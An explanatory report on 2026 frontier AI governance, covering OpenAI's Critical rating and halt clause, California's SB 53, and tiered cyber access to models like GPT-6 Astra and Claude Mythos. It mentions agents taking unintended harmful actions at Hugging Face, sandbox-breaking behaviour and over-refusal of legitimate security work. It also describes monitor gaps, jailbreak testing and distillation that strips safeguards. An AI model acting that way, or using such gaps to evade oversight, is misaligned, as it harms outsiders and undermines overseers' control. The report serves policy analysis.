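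OpenAI appears to have published only parts of a Critical standard, never a full document. Its 18 August post gives examples of the new security requirements. On 1 September it came closer to a standard by describing what safeguards for a model like Astra have to achieve. They must robustly prevent malicious users from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or from carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. They must also quickly detect and contain misaligned actions that could do significant harm. OpenAI set no thresholds for meeting these goals, so an outsider can't use them to check whether the safeguards were good enough. It also published them four days after the large training run had restarted.

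In OpenAI's defence, the clause requires it to specify a standard, not to publish one, and a complete description of its security would help attackers. OpenAI must also have had some standard by 7 August, because it separated the Astra work that met its requirements from the work that did not. But on 18 August it described requirements that it had "defined and started implementing" over the previous weeks, so some work on Astra probably continued while OpenAI was still developing the standard.

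The requirement to "halt" development is harder for OpenAI to meet. OpenAI stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements, while most readers would take halting development to mean stopping training. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company said it was not pausing research or customer products. The two-week pause was broader, but OpenAI links it to the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

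OpenAI could reply that the halt clause did not yet apply, because it did not find Astra to be Critical until 1 September and by then considered the safeguards sufficient. This fits the wording but would make the clause very weak, because a developer could avoid ever halting by delaying the formal rating until its safeguards were ready. The framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical, so OpenAI evidently did not want precautions to wait for the rating.

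A better defence is that a complete halt would have been counterproductive. OpenAI needed to run Astra to find out whether it was Critical, and to train it to stay within its instructions. The 2023 version allowed for this by exempting safety work. In August, however, OpenAI went beyond safety work and also continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls.

Outside reactions in August mostly concerned whether the pause was a good sign, not the wording of the clause. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it positive and a possible guide for others, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She argued that the aim should be enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not a delay of fixed length. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, considered the effort legitimate and thought that without it, more researchers would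 have joined the several senior safety staff who had recently left. But he warned that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was actually stopping.

OpenAI seems to have followed the purpose of the rule better than its wording. It delayed a valuable product, held back its largest training run and committed substantial resources to monitoring. But it neither set a Critical standard in a revised framework before a model reached that level nor came to a full stop when one did, and someone who read the framework in April 2025 would have expected one or the other.

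OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Cyber and both GPT-6.2 models Critical, and appears not to have published a revised framework by early December 2026. On 18 November it said that it currently uses sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release. That account is useful but does not replace the halt clause, which still refers to a standard that outsiders have not seen.

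### California's SB 53

OpenAI wrote the framework and can change it, so outsiders can enforce it only if a law requires the company to follow it. The closest thing to such a law in the United States is California's SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 requires major AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and follow it (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). It also prohibits misleading statements about whether they have followed it.

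SB 53 largely lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A developer that promises more can therefore break the law by doing something that would be legal for a developer that promised less. This gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises loosely.

Only California's Attorney General can bring a case, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Legislators had reduced it from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. They also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A fine of that size would probably cost OpenAI less than delaying a frontier model by a month, so damage to its reputation may be the greater deterrent.

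The same amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosure requirements. Companies instead send confidential summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This matters especially for Critical models, because the rating's extra duties apply during development, when the public has the least information.

### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

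In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, OpenAI faced the first public accusation that it had broken the law. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

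OpenAI replied that the framework requires these safeguards only when a model with High hacking ability also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relying on indirect ones.

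The Midas Project doubted that such tests could rule out autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The text supports the critics' reading more than OpenAI's, though not decisively. The framework's table puts the condition about long-range autonomy in the risk column. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a High model and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI's reading still makes some sense, because a safeguard is meant to address the risk beside it, and the table describes that risk as arising together with autonomy.

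The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No ruling or enforcement action appears to have followed by early December 2026, so nobody knows how a court would treat an ambiguous promise. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

### Whether SB 53 covers the halt clause

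The Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as the document that California's SB 53 makes binding. But since May 2026, OpenAI has named its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the document that meets its duties under the law, and that framework has no halt clause. It rules out releasing a model whose remaining risk is too high, and in some cases it also covers models used only inside the company.

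OpenAI could therefore probably break the halt clause in its Preparedness Framework without breaking its official SB 53 framework. A prosecutor might argue that the two documents should be read together, because OpenAI says that both describe its practices and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes decisions. But OpenAI also says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, which suggests that it regards those parts as voluntary.

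The ban on misleading statements may be easier to apply. If OpenAI knew that Astra's safeguards were inadequate when it told the public that they sufficiently minimized the risk, the Attorney General could bring a case regardless of what the framework required. There is no public evidence that OpenAI knew this, and the good-faith exception would protect an honest mistake.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. The request came a month after the company disclosed the Hugging Face attack (Fortune, 2026). According to The Next Web, OpenAI had by then also supported stricter versions in New York and Illinois, as part of a strategy to build a national standard from compatible state laws while Congress remains deadlocked.

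## Who may use a Critical model

Neither California's law nor OpenAI's framework specifies who may use a Critical model once it has safeguards. Developers tried several approaches in 2026. Anthropic doesn't rate its models for hacking, but in April it released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were selling restricted versions of their strongest models to the public and giving approved users less restricted versions.

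### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, admitted cyber defenders and companies that provide critical software. They could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic said at the time that it hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, but separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests for signs of hacking. When they found any, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Glasswing partners could use Claude Mythos 5, which had the cyber safeguards lifted. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

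Anthropic acknowledged that the classifiers would also flag harmless requests, and accepted this to release the model sooner. It reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor guide to how often they affect security researchers, whose ordinary work is what the classifiers are designed to detect.

### OpenAI's tiers

Daybreak is OpenAI's scheme for approved defenders. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the two tiers that OpenAI introduced in August. Daybreak Blue gives access to general-purpose models without the filters that normally screen requests about hacking. It is meant for work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and the models can still refuse. Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for exploit work, which refuse far less.

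OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of Daybreak organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to Daybreak Blue later, and warned that the safeguards would initially obstruct legitimate work more than it ultimately wanted.

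GPT-6 Cyber, the version of Astra trained for security research, has never been open to the public. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI offered it to selected Daybreak Red customers in November and planned to include all Red customers within weeks. The company also used Daybreak Blue to extend early testing of Astra to more organisations and individual researchers. Google's similar Fairwind Program gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber restrictions.

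### The November releases

Anthropic kept its two-version arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. Organisations can apply for Mythos through a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that large business customers can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the programme, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws. These customers can use the model to find flaws but cannot give it any task they like.

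Anthropic also loosened restrictions on the public version, Fable 5.2, which blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust.

Eight days later, OpenAI instead made GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical, generally available but tightened the default limits on hacking. According to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledged that both were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. In early tests, it had also been easier to prompt them into breaking their rules, so OpenAI adjusted what they refuse. At launch, only a small group approved for Daybreak Red could use GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals.

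| Release in 2026 | General public | Approved users |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | No access | Glasswing partners |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Fable 5; a weaker model answers cyber requests | Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Full safeguards | Fewer restrictions for a few testers, later through Daybreak Blue |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | No access | Daybreak Red |
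| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November | Fable 5.2, with fewer blocks than before | Mythos 5.2 by application or through Claude Security |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November | Stricter limits than GPT-6 Astra | Fewer refusals from Astra for a small Daybreak Red group |

### The layers between a user and the ability

OpenAI trains Astra to refuse requests that its safety policy prohibits. It can apply a stricter setting to accounts it considers higher-risk, so that the model also refuses most of the dual-use work it would do for other users.

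A second layer checks conversations as they happen. A fast classifier looks for anything related to hacking and passes it to another AI model, which compares the response with OpenAI's rules and blocks it if the risk is too high. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors patterns inside Astra while it writes. If these patterns suggest harmful text is coming, the system pauses the output until a separate check clears it. For users outside the trusted-access scheme, these monitors block large-scale searches for flaws and the development of exploit chains.

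An attacker can divide the work among several sessions or accounts, so a single request may look innocent. OpenAI therefore also looks for patterns in account activity, such as repeated attempts to chain exploits. It can respond with closer monitoring, stricter blocking, suspension or a ban. Companies that build products on Astra can attach an identifier to each of their own users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

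Daybreak users go through identity checks and make legal declarations about their work. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device used to log in, so a stolen password alone isn't enough for access. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI restricts high-risk tools to approved internet addresses, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Security firms can use the models for clients, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) specifies that access stays with the firm.

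A separate monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions to catch it overstepping a customer's instructions, and can pause or end a task. It does not cover one developer interface and cannot automatically pause some requests sent through another. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after harm has happened.

Several imperfect layers can together provide good protection. Suppose the model wrongly complies with 8.5% of dangerous requests and the monitors miss 10% of dangerous requests. If the two layers failed independently, 0.85% would get through. But an attacker searches for requests that defeat both, so the real figure could be much higher. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the refusals and the classifiers separately to make them less likely to fail on the same requests.

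### What the test figures show

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In one of OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests (error range 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The ranges don't overlap, so chance is very unlikely to explain the improvement.

The test is "static", which suggests a fixed set of requests, whereas a determined attacker would learn from each refusal and try again. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 83%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because they would resemble one another, and OpenAI might restrict the account before the twentieth. The 8.5% figure also appears to measure only the model's own refusals, so other safeguards might stop some of the requests that the model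 fails to refuse. An answer to a forbidden request is also not necessarily a working exploit.

A high score can also mean that a model refuses too much. GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released later, scored 87.5% on the same test, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's high scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate.

The figures for Daybreak Blue measure how much useful work the safeguards allow. Access to Blue raised the share of proof-of-concept exploits that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. For red-teaming tasks, in which defenders imitate an attack, the share rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. With Blue, Astra completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws.

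The same model produced both results, so the difference comes from permission, not skill. For this kind of work, the safeguards are evidently what holds an ordinary user back, and approval for Blue removes most of that protection. The test was designed to find out whether the safeguards obstruct defenders, so the 2.4% does not measure how well they would withstand someone trying to get round them.

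Even with Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a test of more advanced work, such as developing exploit chains and bypassing logins. GPT-5.6 Cyber, the specialised model then available through Daybreak Red, completed 95% in the same kind of test. This suggests a clear boundary between the tiers, but Astra also had Blue access when it achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, where it turned known browser flaws into full exploits. Blue users can apparently use Astra for a good deal of exploit work, depending on the form of the task.

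### What outside testers found

OpenAI hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks in Astra. They could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, which an ordinary user cannot. A jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI prohibits without making the model much worse at the task, and none of the four organisations found one that met this standard.

OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company says it has since added protections against them. Its testers had an advantage because they could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safety rules. Still, the finding shows that there were jailbreaks to find, even though the outside teams had not succeeded. OpenAI expects any model of this kind to have some "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, and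 aims to make finding them slow and expensive.

Most tests of Fable 5 before its release were also encouraging. Participants in a scheme that rewarded breaking the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. An outside partner tried 30 publicly known techniques on single harmful requests, and Fable complied with none of the requests. However, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak within a brief testing period.

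Within days of the release, a jailbreak led the US government to act against the model. The incident does not contradict the earlier results, because a jailbreak can be serious without being universal. It does show that a few weeks of testing can guarantee little once a model has many users. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, and the main worry is new ones.

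### Wide access or narrow access

OpenAI argues that access should be wide because attackers will use AI at great speed and scale and defenders have little time to prepare. Mozilla's experience supports this. Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer, told Help Net Security that each round of work with Claude on Firefox had left fewer and subtler bugs. Yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities, so a defender without the newest model can't assume it has found every bug.

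Many defenders complain that the models refuse legitimate work too often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Some researchers object specifically to the limits on Daybreak Blue. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports their argument that attackers can use open-weight models with the protections removed, while defenders face refusals. This objection is strongest for tasks that open-weight models already do well. Attackers without access to the newest models have no such advantage in work that only those models can do.

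The case for narrow access is that one leak may be enough to cause serious harm. If each approved account has a 0.1% chance of falling into the wrong hands in a year, the chance that at least one does is about 5% with 50 accounts and about 95% with 3,000. OpenAI reports that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. Narrow access does not guarantee security, though. VKTR ran a headline about an unauthorised group that reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous" AI days after its launch.

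OpenAI can close a stolen account, but the thief might not need it for long. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest simulated network in 5 hours and 18 minutes in one run. A monitor that raised the alarm the next day could therefore be too late, and the thief would still have any exploits saved before the account was closed.

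Tiers are a reasonable compromise because most defenders benefit mainly from finding and fixing flaws, which Daybreak Blue allows in full, while attackers need working exploits. The division is imperfect, since defenders sometimes have to write an exploit to learn whether a flaw is dangerous. Tiers also leave out organisations that cannot use the tools. A water utility with one IT person is unlikely to apply for Daybreak, so it would probably benefit only through a security firm or patches that others write.

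### How long the restrictions can matter

Some people doubt that access rules will matter for long, because open-weight models keep catching up. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months at hacking, which appears to be its latest measurement. The low end comes from short tasks, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. The high end comes from longer attacks against simulated networks, on which it matched a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker because it rests on fewer tests.

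If the gap stays the same, an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. According to Fakti, AISI made a similar but less exact forecast in December, saying that abilities comparable to those it had just tested may appear in open-weight models in 2027. However, AISI cautioned in July that its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the unusually large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

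Releasing a model to the public may shorten the gap, because others can then distill it. They train a new model on its answers, and the new model can reproduce some of its abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says this happens to Claude on an industrial scale, and that Fable 5.2's protections cut the data the copiers collected by 90% to 99%.

Restrictions on Astra will do little to keep its present abilities from attackers once an open-weight equivalent appears, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after people have downloaded it. A delay of half a year is still valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws that newcomers with such a model could otherwise exploit. This favours giving defenders early access, since withholding Astra from them as well as from attackers would leave the same flaws unfixed when the delay ended.

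### The US government's part

In June 2026 a presidential order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the US government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the government then went further.

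On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw both by using export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July with the new classifier. The jailbreak concerned the safeguards on the public version, but the withdrawal also took Mythos 5 away from approved defenders for 19 days. That is a substantial part of a lead that may last only four to seven months, though some defenders may still have had Mythos Preview.

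OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Neither intervention followed from a Critical rating, since OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High and Anthropic does not use the scale. The government was evidently making its own judgement about which models were dangerous. It is hard to know how it made that judgement, because the administration was still refusing in early November to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

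Lawfare's analysis concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice. The argument is persuasive about the effect on companies, because a developer that has seen the government force a rival's product off the market has a strong reason to accept a "voluntary" review. But a normal licensing system has published criteria and usually a way to appeal. Without them, a developer can't know in advance which safeguards will be enough, and the public can't tell whether the government is treating companies alike.

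Government involvement may also affect customers' privacy. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse, but in November it began testing an alternative in which the customer holds the stored data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* advises businesses that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now closely related.

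Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals from members of Congress that would give the government explicit powers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would establish ordinary licensing by requiring approval before an advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, but would still let the regulator block a dangerous model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

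None of the three was law by 4 December 2026. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so even if Congress had passed it that day, they would not have applied until mid-2028. If open-weight models keep improving at their present pace, anyone will be able to download an equivalent of Astra more than a year before then.
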